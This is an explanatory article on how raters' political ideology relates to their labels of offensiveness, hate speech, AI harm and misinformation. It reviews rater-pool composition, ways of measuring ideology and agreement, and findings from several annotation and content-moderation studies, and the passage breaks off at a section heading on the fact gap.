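# Political ideology as a predictor of AI harm and misinformation ratings

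## Rating tasks, political ideology and how disagreement is measured

Many AI systems learn from human judgments about what is offensive, hateful, harmful or false. Companies and researchers pay people, called raters or annotators, to label comments, headlines or chatbot conversations, then use the labels to build and test software. Raters often disagree, and in the United States, where most of the research comes from, some of the disagreement follows political lines. In this research, ideology usually means where a person places themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative.

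### From labels to AI systems

To build a toxicity classifier (a program that scores text for abuse) or a safety filter (a program that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot), a team first collects items and has several people rate each one, usually three to five according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The team then merges the ratings into one label per item. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for chatbot safety filters, about twelve trained annotators worked at a time, without seeing each other's labels. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) reused that data, taking the majority label and counting ties as unsafe.

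Merging the points on a rating scale discards information about how unsure or divided raters were, so a classifier trained on the merged labels can't learn from it. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), raters used a graded harm scale so that they could express doubt, but the researchers reduced the ratings to safe or harmful before training.

The majority vote also depends on which raters are recruited. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) ran a pilot with 117 raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks; 66% were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% independents. If a team draws five raters at random from a pool like that, Democrats will be the majority about 78% of the time. Weerasooriya and colleagues noticed the imbalance because they had asked raters about their party, and they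 reserved places for each group in the main study. The DICES data can't be checked this way, because Aroyo and colleagues, who collected around 100 ratings per conversation in their US sample, recorded each rater's gender, race and age but not politics.

Language models now do some of the labeling. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users contradict them, one model labeled every response and an expert checked a sample of 320. Models can agree with each other more often than people do when both read the same written definition. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people failed to agree unanimously on intent in about 30.1% of conversations in the non-violent crime category, compared with about 8.4% for three models. But someone still has to write the definition,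 and models also disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of items.

Researchers who wanted toxicity scores without hiring raters long relied on Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call it the de facto standard and describe how heavily several research fields came to depend on this one proprietary tool. The service ends on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

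### One comment, four questions

Weerasooriya and colleagues had raters judge YouTube comments posted under videos from CNN, Fox News or MSNBC. In one comment about COVID, the writer complains of "more fear-mongering," says that "only .006% of people die of covid," and adds that Russia has no motive to lie about its deaths. The comment contains no swearing. Most Democratic raters marked it offensive, but most Republican raters did not.

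The comment mixes a factual claim with contempt for whoever is giving the warnings. The claim is vague, since "people" could mean everyone or only the infected, and could mean Americans or Russians. If it means the US population, .006% comes to about 20,000 deaths, but the country passed a million deaths in 2022. A rater can object to the claim or the contempt, and a single "offensive" label doesn't show which.

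Studies put at least four different questions to raters about items like this:

- Does it offend you? Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked how toxic, hateful, disrespectful or offensive a post seemed "to you," and separately how much it could seem so "to anyone."
- Is it hateful or harmful? This concerns effects on people, whatever the rater's own feelings. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, had raters score requests to an AI assistant from 0 (a question about the weather) to 100 (a question about how to traffic children).
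- Is it false or misleading? Aroyo and colleagues asked whether a conversation contained theories that are demonstrably false or outdated. An answer to this kind of question is a misinformation label.
- Should it come down? Weerasooriya and colleagues asked whether social media should allow each comment. This is a removal judgment.

Raters can reasonably find a comment offensive without thinking it harmful, or the reverse. A rater who lost a parent to COVID might find the comment offensive and know the figure is wrong, but not call it harmful because she doubts that one sneering comment under a news video will change what anybody does. She would rather see people answer it than have YouTube delete it. Her neighbor, who has heard worse and takes no offense, might think it could put someone off a vaccine and want it deleted.

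Real raters also distinguish between finding content offensive or harmful and wanting it removed, so results depend on which question a study asks. In the Weerasooriya study, Democrats and Republicans each wanted only 23% of the general political comments they had marked offensive barred from social media, and independents wanted 17% barred. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed US adults false headlines, such as one accusing Joe Biden of breaking his own mask mandate hours after signing it, and told them that fact-checkers had found the headlines false. Democrats said the platform should remove a headline 69% of the time, but would report it as harmful only 49% of the time.

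Some studies word their questions in ways that blur separate judgments. Sap's first question covers four adjectives with a single answer, and the team then averaged the "to you" and "to anyone" answers into one offensiveness score. Averaging is defensible overall, because the two answers correlated at 0.86 (a correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that two measures rise together in a straight line). For posts whose only fault was swearing, the correlation fell to 0.70. People seem more likely to think "this doesn't bother me, but it will bother somebody" about a swear word than about a racist remark.

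Weerasooriya's raters never said whether they thought the COVID figure was false. The researchers suggest that Democrats may have taken offense because the comment clashed with liberal views, but this is a guess, and other explanations fit the same labels. Partisan bias would mean that raters judged the comment by a different standard because of which political side it helps. Reasonable disagreement would mean that informed, careful people weighed the comment differently without anyone making a mistake. A standpoint would mean that one group's social position, and its critical reflection on that position, had given it a better understanding of what the comment does.

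### How researchers measure ideology

Researchers most often measure political ideology by asking people to report their own. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asks people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. The question takes one line in a questionnaire, which suits a rating task where workers earn a few cents per item.

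People do not agree on what "liberal" and "conservative" mean. Yeung and Quek (2024), in *Self-reported political ideology*, surveyed 3,828 Americans and quizzed many of them on textbook definitions of the two words. The scores were not much better than guessing. In an experiment within the survey, one group got the standard ideology question, a second got it with definitions added, and a third got the definitions without the words "liberal" and "conservative." With the standard question, self-placement correlated with party at 0.58. Without the labels, the correlation fell to 0.26, and the most common answer among both Democrats and Republicans became the middle of the scale.

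Yeung and Quek conclude that the standard question partly measures attachment to a political side (symbolic ideology) as well as views about policy (operational ideology). Some of the drop may come from their own wording, which puts traditional values and small government at the same end of the scale, so that a person who wants only one of them can only choose the middle. Even so, when self-placement predicts harm labels, the standard question cannot show whether the cause is policy views or loyalty to a side.

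Party identification is even simpler and is the right measure for a study of party loyalty, but it reveals less about beliefs. Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that their three options (Democrat, Republican, independent) don't identify raters who are conservative on spending and liberal on social questions. The "independent" option also combines people with different leanings. In the Gallup polling the paper cites, about 48% of independents leaned Democratic and 42% Republican. Appel and colleagues analyzed only people who identified with one of the two parties, so their results don't cover independents.

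A rater with mixed views lands in the middle of a single left-right scale, beside someone with no opinions at all. Separate social and economic scales can tell them apart. Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2025) compared self-identification with agreement on policy stances because they considered the validity of a single left-right dimension uncertain. Longer questionnaires tend to predict related attitudes better. In *Issues Behind the Measurement of Political Orientation*, Lee and Eshleman Latimer (2024) pooled 511 results from 108 articles and found that the average correlation with such attitudes was 0.27 for single-question measures and 0.35 to 0.39 for measures with several questions. But half of the 30 longer scales they examined had no economic questions, and over 80% of the scales were based on US or other Western politics. A scale built around American arguments over abortion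 and guns may not usefully distinguish between raters in India.

Platforms can also infer users' politics from their behavior. Community Notes, the system on X in which users rate each other's fact-checks, gives every rater a score based on past ratings, and this score correlates closely with left-right ideology. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) counts raters below −0.15 as left-leaning and those above 0.15 as right-leaning. This method needs no survey, so raters can't misreport their politics. But the score is poorly suited to explaining ratings because it is calculated from them.

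### How researchers measure disagreement

Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who label at random will still match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label 100 comments, each marks 30 as offensive, and they agree on 80. At those rates, chance would have them both answer "offensive" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both answer "not offensive" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. If each marks only 10 comments as offensive and they still agree on 80, then they never marked the same comment as offensive. Chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa drops to −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

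A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and researchers commonly call 0.41 to 0.60 moderate. Moderate agreement is normal for this kind of work. Two experts using the same written codebook reached 0.54 in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, and the safe-or-harmful labels in *Paved with True Intents* reached 0.55. So a low kappa between Democrats and Republicans, such as the 0.34 on general political comments in the Weerasooriya study, is evidence of a political gap only if people of the same party agree with each other more than that. The 0.34 is also not directly comparable with figures for pairs of individuals, because it compares the two groups' majority verdicts, which smooth out individual differences.

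Researchers use regression to find the direction of a gap, which kappa does not give. Regression fits a formula that predicts ratings from traits of the rater, the item or both. A coefficient is the change in the predicted rating for a one-step change in a trait, with the other traits held fixed. If ideology runs from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative) and harm ratings run from 0 to 100, a coefficient of −2 means that each step toward the conservative end lowers the predicted rating by 2 points, so predicted ratings at the two ends of the ideology scale differ by 12 points.

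The sign of an ideology coefficient depends on how ideology is coded. Sap and colleagues score liberals 0 and conservatives 1, while Li and colleagues give liberals the higher numbers, so a negative coefficient has opposite meanings in the two papers. A coefficient near zero doesn't prove that liberals and conservatives agree, because conservatives may rate some kinds of item higher and others lower, and the differences cancel. Controlling for other variables can also change what the coefficient measures. Among Sap's raters, politics correlated at 0.70 with a scale of racist beliefs. When a regression includes both, the ideology coefficient compares liberals and conservatives who have the same score on that scale, which is a narrower and less typical comparison than one between liberals and conservatives overall.

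The share of variance explained, written R², is the fraction of the variation in ratings that a trait accounts for. Suppose a liberal scores two comments 80 and 30, and a conservative scores them 70 and 20. The liberal is 10 points higher both times, but ideology explains only about 4% of the variance. The difference between the comments explains the other 96%, because they are 50 points apart. If the milder comment is removed, ideology explains all of the variance, even though the raters' scores for the remaining comment are the same. A trait that explains little variance can still affect moderation. If a filter blocks comments that score 75 or more, it blocks the first comment under the liberal's rating and allows it under the conservative's.

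The same thing happens in published results. Li and colleagues had 100 Americans rate 150 prompts that ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variance, while the raters' demographic and psychological traits, including politics, together explained 2.3%. In Sap's study, politics had a correlation of −0.37 with offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts, which corresponds to about 14% of the variance. The different subject matter surely accounts for some of the contrast. But Sap and colleagues also averaged each person's ratings over five posts of the same kind before computing the correlation, which removes the differences between posts and leaves mostly differences between people.

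## Liberal and conservative ratings of offensiveness, hate speech and AI harm

In an early measurement of the political gap, Sap and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts. More conservative participants tended to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.37, though it is easy to read too much into this figure. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, such as "Where is white history month? Why can't I have white pride day?" Five used African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and contained neither prejudice nor swear words. The other five, such as a complaint about mosquito bites, contained swearing but little else to object to.

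Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist than liberals did, and the correlation with conservatism was stronger for the racism ratings (−0.44). Conservatives found swearing more offensive than liberals did (0.17). They were also slightly more likely to rate the dialect posts as racist, but that correlation (0.08) fell just short of statistical significance. Politics was not significantly correlated with how offensive people found the dialect posts.

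The evidence on African American English comes mainly from a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Conservatives rated posts in the dialect as both more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Unlike those in the larger study, these dialect posts could contain swearing, so part of the gap in offensiveness ratings could reflect the dislike of swearing that conservatives showed in the larger study. Swearing is a poor explanation for the gap in racism ratings, because politics did not predict whether people in the larger study called ordinary swearing racist. A reclaimed slur (a racial insult that some Black speakers use among themselves without hostility) may account for some of that gap. The coefficient for conservatism was 0.47 for posts containing the slur, compared with 0.21 for the dialect posts as a whole.

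In the smaller study, politics did not significantly predict ratings of anti-Black posts, though raters' beliefs about race and about the harm of hate speech did. The study may have been too small to detect a link with politics, since about 52 of its 173 raters were conservative. According to the paper's abstract, conservatives are less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic, but each finding depends mostly on one of the two studies. The finding about anti-Black posts also depends on five posts. With 641 raters, the researchers could measure reactions to those five quite precisely, but another five might have given a different figure.

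White raters, who made up 85% of the pool, gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness score of 3.59 out of 5, so the correlation also doesn't mean that conservatives found the posts harmless. Much of the disagreement was probably about how offensive they were.

### The politics of rater pools

Sap and colleagues used a screening survey to recruit a politically diverse group, but 59% of participants in the larger study were liberal and 29% were conservative, with 54% and 30% in the smaller one. They also note that some hate speech datasets, including an earlier one of Sap's, used raters chosen for their liberal views.

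Weerasooriya and colleagues used a stricter rule in their main study, reserving at least six of the 20 rater places on every comment for each of the three political groups. They reran the pilot batches under the same rule. The final pool had 267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 independents.

An uneven mix of liberal and conservative raters distorts a dataset's labels more than it distorts research on how the two groups differ. If a researcher compares the average liberal rating with the average conservative rating, having twice as many liberals only makes the conservative average less precise. But a dataset's labels combine ratings from both groups in proportion to how many of each signed up. If the two groups object to different things, the labels will miss more of what conservatives object to when liberals outnumber them.

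A team with few conservative raters might ask its liberal raters to guess what conservatives would find offensive. Weerasooriya and colleagues tested this kind of guess, which they call vicarious offense.

### News comments, guns and abortion

Weerasooriya and colleagues collected labels for 2,310 YouTube comments: 1,110 on general news, 600 containing the word "gun" and 600 containing the word "abortion." They ran nine automatic offensiveness classifiers over a much larger collection and took equal numbers of general comments flagged by nearly all, about half and almost none of the classifiers. This nonrandom sample therefore contains far more borderline comments than an ordinary comment section, and probably more disagreement.

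Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, came out as follows when the researchers compared the majority verdicts of each pair of groups:

| Groups compared | General news | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |

Even the highest level of agreement, 0.43, is only moderate. On abortion and guns, Democrats and Republicans agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

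The abortion column looks like a political divide, because independents and Republicans still agreed with each other while Democrats agreed with neither. The gun column is, for now, weak evidence of a partisan gap. If Democrats and Republicans held clear and opposed views about which gun comments were offensive, their labels should have been negatively related, and independents should have agreed at least a little with one side. Instead, all three figures are close to zero, which would also happen if people within each party disagreed among themselves and the majority labels were partly accidental. Kappa figures for raters of the same party on gun comments would show which explanation is right.

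For the vicarious labels, each rater also predicted how the other two groups would react. On general news, Republicans' predictions for Democrats matched the Democrats' own labels with a kappa of 0.38, and the kappa for Democrats predicting Republicans was 0.37. Independents predicted Democrats best, at 0.46. On abortion, the predictions were no better than chance, with a kappa of −0.05 for Republicans predicting Democrats and −0.01 for Democrats predicting Republicans.

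Republicans and independents agreed about which abortion comments would offend Democrats (0.57), but their predictions did not match Democrats' own labels. Some of the mismatch may arise because Democrats' labels were erratic, which makes them impossible to predict. But a similar pattern appeared on general news, where each group's own labels were less erratic. Democrats and independents agreed with each other about what would offend Republicans (0.49) more than either agreed with Republicans. A team that asked its liberal raters to stand in for conservatives could therefore mistake consistent answers for accurate ones.

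In the study, Republicans marked 94% of general comments containing the word "fuck" as offensive and Democrats 88%, which is consistent with Sap's result on swearing.

### Similar totals, different sentences

In *The Relevance of Value Systems for Offensive Language Detection*, Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2026) kept the wording constant and changed only the topic, which helps show what each side objects to. For each of 212 topics, from abortion and guns to wearing flip-flops, they wrote up to 12 neutral sentences about an unnamed person. In six of them the person favors the thing: approves of it, strongly supports it, does it, does it more than anyone, lets others do it or encourages others to do it. In the other six the person disapproves of it, finds it completely unacceptable, doesn't do it, never does it, discourages others from it or prevents them from doing it. For pornography, one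 sentence is "(S)he approves of consuming pornography" and another is about preventing other people from consuming it.

The researchers recruited four groups of Americans: conservatives, liberals, committed Christians and people very concerned about the environment. Five people from each group rated every sentence, and the majority decided the group's label. Of the 2,532 sentences, conservatives marked 702 as offensive and liberals marked 722, or 28% and 29% of the sentences on which each group reached a clear verdict. At least one group marked 1,339 sentences as offensive, but only 152 were marked by all four.

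Conservatives and liberals marked similar numbers of sentences as offensive but often disagreed about which ones. The correlation between their labels was 0.19, which implies that they had only about 300 offensive sentences in common and that each group marked roughly 400 more that the other did not. Agreement within each group was much higher. When a second set of five people from the same group relabeled 200 sentences, kappa was 0.64 between the two conservative panels and 0.66 between the two liberal panels. These figures are comparable with the 0.19 because, for yes-or-no labels, correlation and kappa are almost the same when two groups mark nearly the same share of items. A real political gap should produce this pattern, so the disagreement between the groups wasn't just noise.

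The next table shows, for a few of the topics, the percentage of sentences that Wiegand and colleagues' raters marked as offensive. Each percentage is based on about six sentences, so 17% means one sentence.

| Topic | Conservatives: person favors it | Conservatives: person opposes or avoids it | Liberals: person favors it | Liberals: person opposes or avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching children about LGBTQ | 100% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
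| Critical race theory | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Abortion | 100% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Guns | 0% | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| Private prisons | 0% | 17% | 100% | 0% |
| The local police | 0% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Caning children | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

On most of these topics, the two groups objected to opposite sentences. A sentence offended a group when it linked a person to something the group dislikes or distanced the person from something the group likes. The researchers turned this rule into a simple program, using separate ratings of how much each group liked each topic. The program scored 70 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 42 for answering "not offensive" every time and 81 for a single human rater. But both groups found it offensive to say that someone favors caning children, and both objected to most of the sentences about opposing the local police.

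Liberals objected most to sentences in which the person prevents others from doing something (63%, compared with 38% for conservatives). Conservatives objected most to sentences in which the person encourages others (41%, compared with 36% for liberals). Liberals marked none of the sentences about opposing guns, private prisons or trophy hunting, so they were not objecting to bans in general. Much of the difference probably comes from the topic list, which contains many things that American liberals tend to tolerate and conservatives don't, such as nudism, recreational marijuana and open relationships.

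The instructions also limit what the labels can show. The researchers told raters to imagine overhearing strangers talk about a good friend who shares their values, and warned that the remarks might not be meant kindly. They chose this scenario because people more readily admit to taking offense on behalf of a friend. It probably raised the number of offensive labels, since "she never prays" sounds more hostile from a stranger who may be mocking your friend than on a form. Raters also judged whether a remark was "potentially offensive or not" to their own group, so a conservative who wouldn't personally mind a remark could still answer yes because other conservatives would. Such answers may exaggerate how uniform each side is.

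Recruitment also widened the gap between liberal and conservative ratings by excluding most people with mixed views. Conservatives had to call themselves conservative, lean Republican and have voted for the Republican candidate in the last two presidential elections, and liberals had to meet the matching conditions for Democrats. The researchers added these conditions, which made the groups more reliable, because some people chose a political category and then listed values that contradicted it.

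The similar totals are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers also turned away anyone who scored below 3 out of 5 on how easily they take offense. Without this screen, many people had marked virtually nothing as offensive. If such people are more common on one side, the screen would hide that difference. The totals also depend on the topics. In a smaller set of 753 sentences written by online workers, liberals marked 314 as offensive and conservatives 236. Pollution came up in 18% of those sentences, compared with 7% in the main set, and more than a quarter of the offensive ones contained extra hints such as an insult or an accusation of hypocrisy. A different list of topics could easily have put conservatives ahead.

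### What to remove and how much

Two moderators can agree about which posts are worst but disagree about how many to remove. If both rank ten posts in the same order, but one deletes the worst three and the other deletes the worst six, they differ only in how much they want removed. Counting deletions alone would make them look more opposed than they are.

Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, separated the two kinds of disagreement with a conjoint experiment, a survey design in which each participant judges cases whose features the researchers vary at random. In December 2023 they showed 3,357 Americans descriptions of social media posts. Each description gave four features:

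- the group that the posts targeted (Black, Jewish, Palestinian or white people)
- the political party of the person posting
- that person's position (private citizen, elected official or college professor)
- the severity of the posts, from criticism through incivility and dehumanizing language to incitement

Each participant judged four of the 144 possible combinations. The researchers asked participants what they would do with the posts and the user's account if they ran the platform, and avoided the word "censor."

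Random assignment makes it possible to measure the effect of one feature at a time. Participants removed 60.4% of posts targeting Black people and 54.6% of posts targeting white people. Severity, party and position varied at random within both sets, so they should balance out. The difference of about 6 points is therefore the effect of targeting Black people rather than white people. Repeating the calculation separately for Democrats and Republicans shows whether they have the same priorities.

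Democrats and Republicans mostly judged posts in similar ways. Both were more likely to remove posts targeting Black or Jewish people than those targeting white people, and both removed more as the posts became more severe. The poster's party did not affect either side's decisions. Republicans weren't tougher on professors, though the researchers had expected them to be. Democrats were more likely to suspend or ban an elected official than a private citizen.

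Palestinians were the exception among the targets. Democrats were more likely to remove posts that targeted Palestinians than posts that targeted white people, while Republicans treated the two alike. The survey ran during the Israel–Hamas war, so the difference may partly reflect the parties' views of the war then.

Democrats and Republicans differed much more in how much they wanted removed. Under most conditions, Democrats were about 10 to 20 points more likely to act against the posts or the account. This gap is larger than the 6-point difference between posts about Black people and posts about white people, so a participant's party would predict the decision better than which of those two groups the posts attacked. The gap held even for posts that targeted white people and posts written by Democrats, where it would disappear or reverse if each party were simply protecting its own.

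The gap between Democrats and Republicans depended on severity. It was 4.1 points for suspending or banning people who had only criticized a group, but 24.9 points for removing dehumanizing posts. This is consistent with the two parties ranking posts similarly but having different thresholds for action. Few people in either party want to ban someone for criticism, so the parties can't differ much there. They differ more on posts that most Democrats, but not most Republicans, consider bad enough to act on.

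These results seem to conflict with Sap's finding that conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, but the studies differed in design. Sap's raters had to decide for themselves whether a request for a white history month was an attack on Black people, while Solomon and colleagues told their participants whom the posts targeted. People who agree that anti-Black speech is among the worst kinds can still disagree about whether a particular post is an example of it, and that disagreement could affect ratings only in Sap's study. Sap also asked about offensiveness, whereas Solomon asked about removal.

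The shared priorities may also not extend far beyond the four targets. The experiment had no posts about women, immigrants, Muslims, Christians or LGBTQ people. Conservatives and liberals in Wiegand's study disagreed especially sharply on sexuality and gender, so the parties' agreement could well be weaker on posts about those topics.

Participants in the Solomon study also predicted which posts a typical member of each party would remove. Democrats thought Republicans would remove posts against white people more often, and posts against Black people less often, than they did. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove posts against white people and posts against Jewish people. In many of these errors, participants overestimated how selectively the other party would protect its own groups. Weerasooriya's raters had also been bad at guessing what would offend the other party.

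Weerasooriya and colleagues found much less difference between the parties over removal. Of the general comments they found offensive, Democrats and Republicans wanted to bar equal shares. Republicans wanted to bar a slightly larger share on guns (26% to 23%), and Democrats a slightly larger share on abortion (23% to 21%). However, these percentages have a different base, the comments each party marked as offensive, so equal shares can still produce different totals. If Democrats marked 400 comments as offensive and Republicans marked 300, and each wanted 23% of them removed, Democrats would remove 92 and Republicans 69. The material was different too, since most of Weerasooriya's comments were political arguments under news videos rather than attacks on ethnic groups.

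The Solomon study is the better evidence on how much each party would remove, because it had over 1,500 people from each party, matched the sample to the US population and randomized the features. The exact size of the gap between the parties is less certain, because overall support for removal varies widely between surveys. In the Solomon study, between 64% and 85% of participants, depending on their party, would suspend or ban an account for violent posts about an ethnic group. In an earlier study by Pradel and colleagues, which Solomon and colleagues cite for comparison, fewer than 30% would suspend an account for threatening violence against LGBTQ people. A gap of 10 to 20 points in one survey may therefore not appear in another.

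### Requests to AI assistants and chatbot answers

The studies so far concern what people say to or about each other. Raters who label data for AI safety often judge instead whether a chatbot should help with a request or whether its answer is acceptable. On these judgments, the gap between liberals and conservatives changes direction again.

Li and colleagues asked 100 raters to imagine that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate reply to each request. Liberals gave lower harm ratings than conservatives. Men and people with more education also gave lower ratings, while people who used social media often or had seen a lot of toxic behavior online gave higher ones. Each of these differences remained after controlling for the other traits.

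Rater traits explained only about 2% of the variance, compared with 27% for features of the prompts, partly because the researchers had chosen prompts that differed so much. Traits explained about 7% when the researchers accounted for interactions between them, so that politics could matter more for people with certain experiences. Political differences were larger among people who had encountered more toxicity online.

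The direction of the political effect is less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. The regression accounted for prompts that everybody rates high or low, but not for individual raters who tend to give high or low scores. It therefore treated 150 ratings from one liberal as if they were as informative about liberals as one rating each from 150 liberals. With only 100 people in the study, a few unusually relaxed liberals or unusually strict conservatives could produce the result. Liberals' ratings were lower overall, but harm to children in a prompt raised their ratings slightly more than it raised conservatives'.

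In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany judge a chatbot's answers instead of users' requests. Each person rated the answers in five exchanges about gender for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The researchers used a model without safety filtering so that some answers would be objectionable.

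Ideology did not significantly predict ratings of toxicity, bias or helpfulness. Conservatives rated the answers about 27% to 28% higher than liberals did on sensitivity and emotional awareness. These percentages come from a regression on ordered answer categories, so they probably describe a change in odds rather than a difference in points. Gender did predict toxicity ratings, with men rating the answers as 18% less toxic than women did.

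Liberals were clearly more critical than conservatives of these answers' sensitivity, but they didn't rate the answers as more toxic. If the researchers had asked only about toxicity, they would have found no political gap.

The null result on toxicity has weaknesses. Conservatives were underrepresented in the sample, and the researchers pooled Americans with Germans, for whom "conservative" may mean something different. But the regression accounted for each participant's general tendency to give high or low ratings, which makes it a sounder test of ideology than the one on harmful requests. Raters also often disagreed with others on their own side. Agreement on toxicity, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, was only 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, so knowing that a rater is liberal is not enough to predict most of that rater's judgments.

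### Which generalizations hold up

Across these studies, neither liberals nor conservatives consistently see more harm or take more offense. Liberals saw more harm than conservatives in the five anti-Black posts in Sap's larger study and in the sentences that Wiegand's online workers wrote. Conservatives take more offense at swearing, and limited evidence suggests that they also rate requests to AI assistants as more harmful. Ali and colleagues found no significant difference in toxicity ratings.

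A better overall ranking is unlikely, because the total depends on what researchers ask people to rate. Liberals will look stricter on a collection full of racial remarks, and conservatives on one full of swearing and casual sex. Even a finding of equality, like the 702 and 722 offensive sentences, depends on the mix of sentences.

The claim that liberals and conservatives object to different things is much better supported. The best evidence comes from the Wiegand study, where raters agreed far more with their own group than with the other across a wide range of topics. The scenario about the friend and the selection of committed partisans probably inflate the difference, but they seem unlikely to have created opposite reactions to guns and critical race theory by themselves. Sap's results on race and swearing, which come from ordinary ratings of whole posts, show the same pattern on a much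 smaller range of material.

The claim that Democrats want more hate speech removed is also fairly well supported, though the evidence is narrower. It comes mainly from one large experiment about four ethnic groups, and it concerns party membership rather than ideology. The evidence doesn't show why Democrats would remove more. They might think the posts do more damage, or they might agree with Republicans about the damage but put less weight on free speech.

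## Misinformation labels: beliefs about facts, party loyalty and views on removal

The reasons for a partisan gap over removal are easier to study with misinformation than with the hate speech in Solomon's experiment. Researchers can ask people whether they believe a claim, or tell them it is false, and then measure how much disagreement over removal remains.

### What raters can check

A misinformation label differs from a harm label because evidence can settle part of it. If two raters disagree about whether Joe Biden broke his own mask mandate, as the headline claims, they can read the order and find out what he did after signing it. They have no such record for deciding whether the accusation is offensive.

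Most items are less clear-cut than that headline. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, point out that a news article usually makes several claims, some more accurate than others, and can mislead without making any claims. A headline such as "Did the new vaccine cause these deaths?" makes no claim, but many readers will take the answer to be yes.

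Resnick's raters scored whole articles from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading). A separate question asked how harmful it would be for people to be misinformed about the topic, because some raters might otherwise have given low scores to falsehoods about trivial topics. Deciding what was misleading still took a lot of judgment. Four experienced journalists rated the same articles after searching for evidence, and their ratings correlated at only 0.65 on average.

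Fact-checkers also choose which claims to check. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) examined statements checked by two major US fact-checking organizations. The false statements were more likely than the true ones to mention politicians, especially Democrats. Among statements that mentioned politicians, the false ones tended to favor Republicans and the true ones Democrats. This pattern could reflect the claims in circulation or the fact-checkers' selection of them. Either way, a classifier trained on these verdicts might learn to associate attacks on Democrats with falsehood, even if every verdict was correct.

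### Three reasons to disagree about removal

Appel and colleagues distinguish three reasons why Democrats and Republicans might disagree about taking down a false headline:

- A fact gap: they disagree about whether the headline is true.
- Party promotion: they are more lenient toward a headline that helps their own party, whatever they believe about its truth.
- A preference gap: one party wants more false content removed than the other does, whichever party the content helps.

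In the summer of 2021, the researchers surveyed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans from a panel that the polling company Ipsos had recruited to represent US adults. They used 18 political headlines that the fact-checking site Snopes had labeled false. Nine favored Democrats and nine favored Republicans, mostly by attacking politicians on the other side. Each participant saw one headline that helped their own party and one that hurt it, in random order, and was told that fact-checkers had found each one false. This notice was meant to close the fact gap, so that any remaining disagreement would come from party promotion or a preference gap.

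Party promotion and a preference gap produce different patterns. Suppose both parties want to remove 60% of the false headlines that hurt them and 40% of those that help them. Each party would then remove half of the headlines overall, but the two would differ by 20 points on any given headline. This would be party promotion without a preference gap. If Democrats instead want to remove 70% of both kinds and Republicans 35%, there is a preference gap without party promotion.

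The researchers estimated both with one regression:

removal = γD × Democrat + γR × Republican + βD × (Democrat × pro-Democratic headline) + βR × (Republican × pro-Republican headline) + error

Each variable is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. For a Democrat who sees a headline that hurts Democrats, every term except γD and the error is zero, so γD is the share of such headlines that Democrats want removed. βD is the change in that share when the headline helps Democrats instead. A negative βD or βR indicates party promotion, and the difference between γD and γR is the preference gap.

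The estimates were 0.75 for γD, −0.11 for βD, 0.34 for γR and about zero for βR, which gives these levels of support for removal:

| | Headline helps Republicans | Headline helps Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 64% |
| Republicans | 34% | 34% |

Across both kinds of headline, Democrats wanted removal 69% of the time and Republicans 34%. The right-hand column is the best evidence of a preference gap. Party loyalty gave Republicans a reason to want those headlines removed and Democrats a reason to keep them, but Democrats were still 30 percentage points more likely than Republicans to favor removal.

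Democrats showed party promotion but Republicans did not, including when the researchers asked whether participants would report the headline as harmful. Democrats would report 49% of headlines overall and Republicans 27%, but Democrats were 13 percentage points less likely to report a headline that helped their party. Neither party's answers about whether removing the headline would be censorship depended on which party the headline helped. Among participants who gave an opinion, Republicans called removal censorship 65% of the time and Democrats 29%.

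### The fact gap that remained

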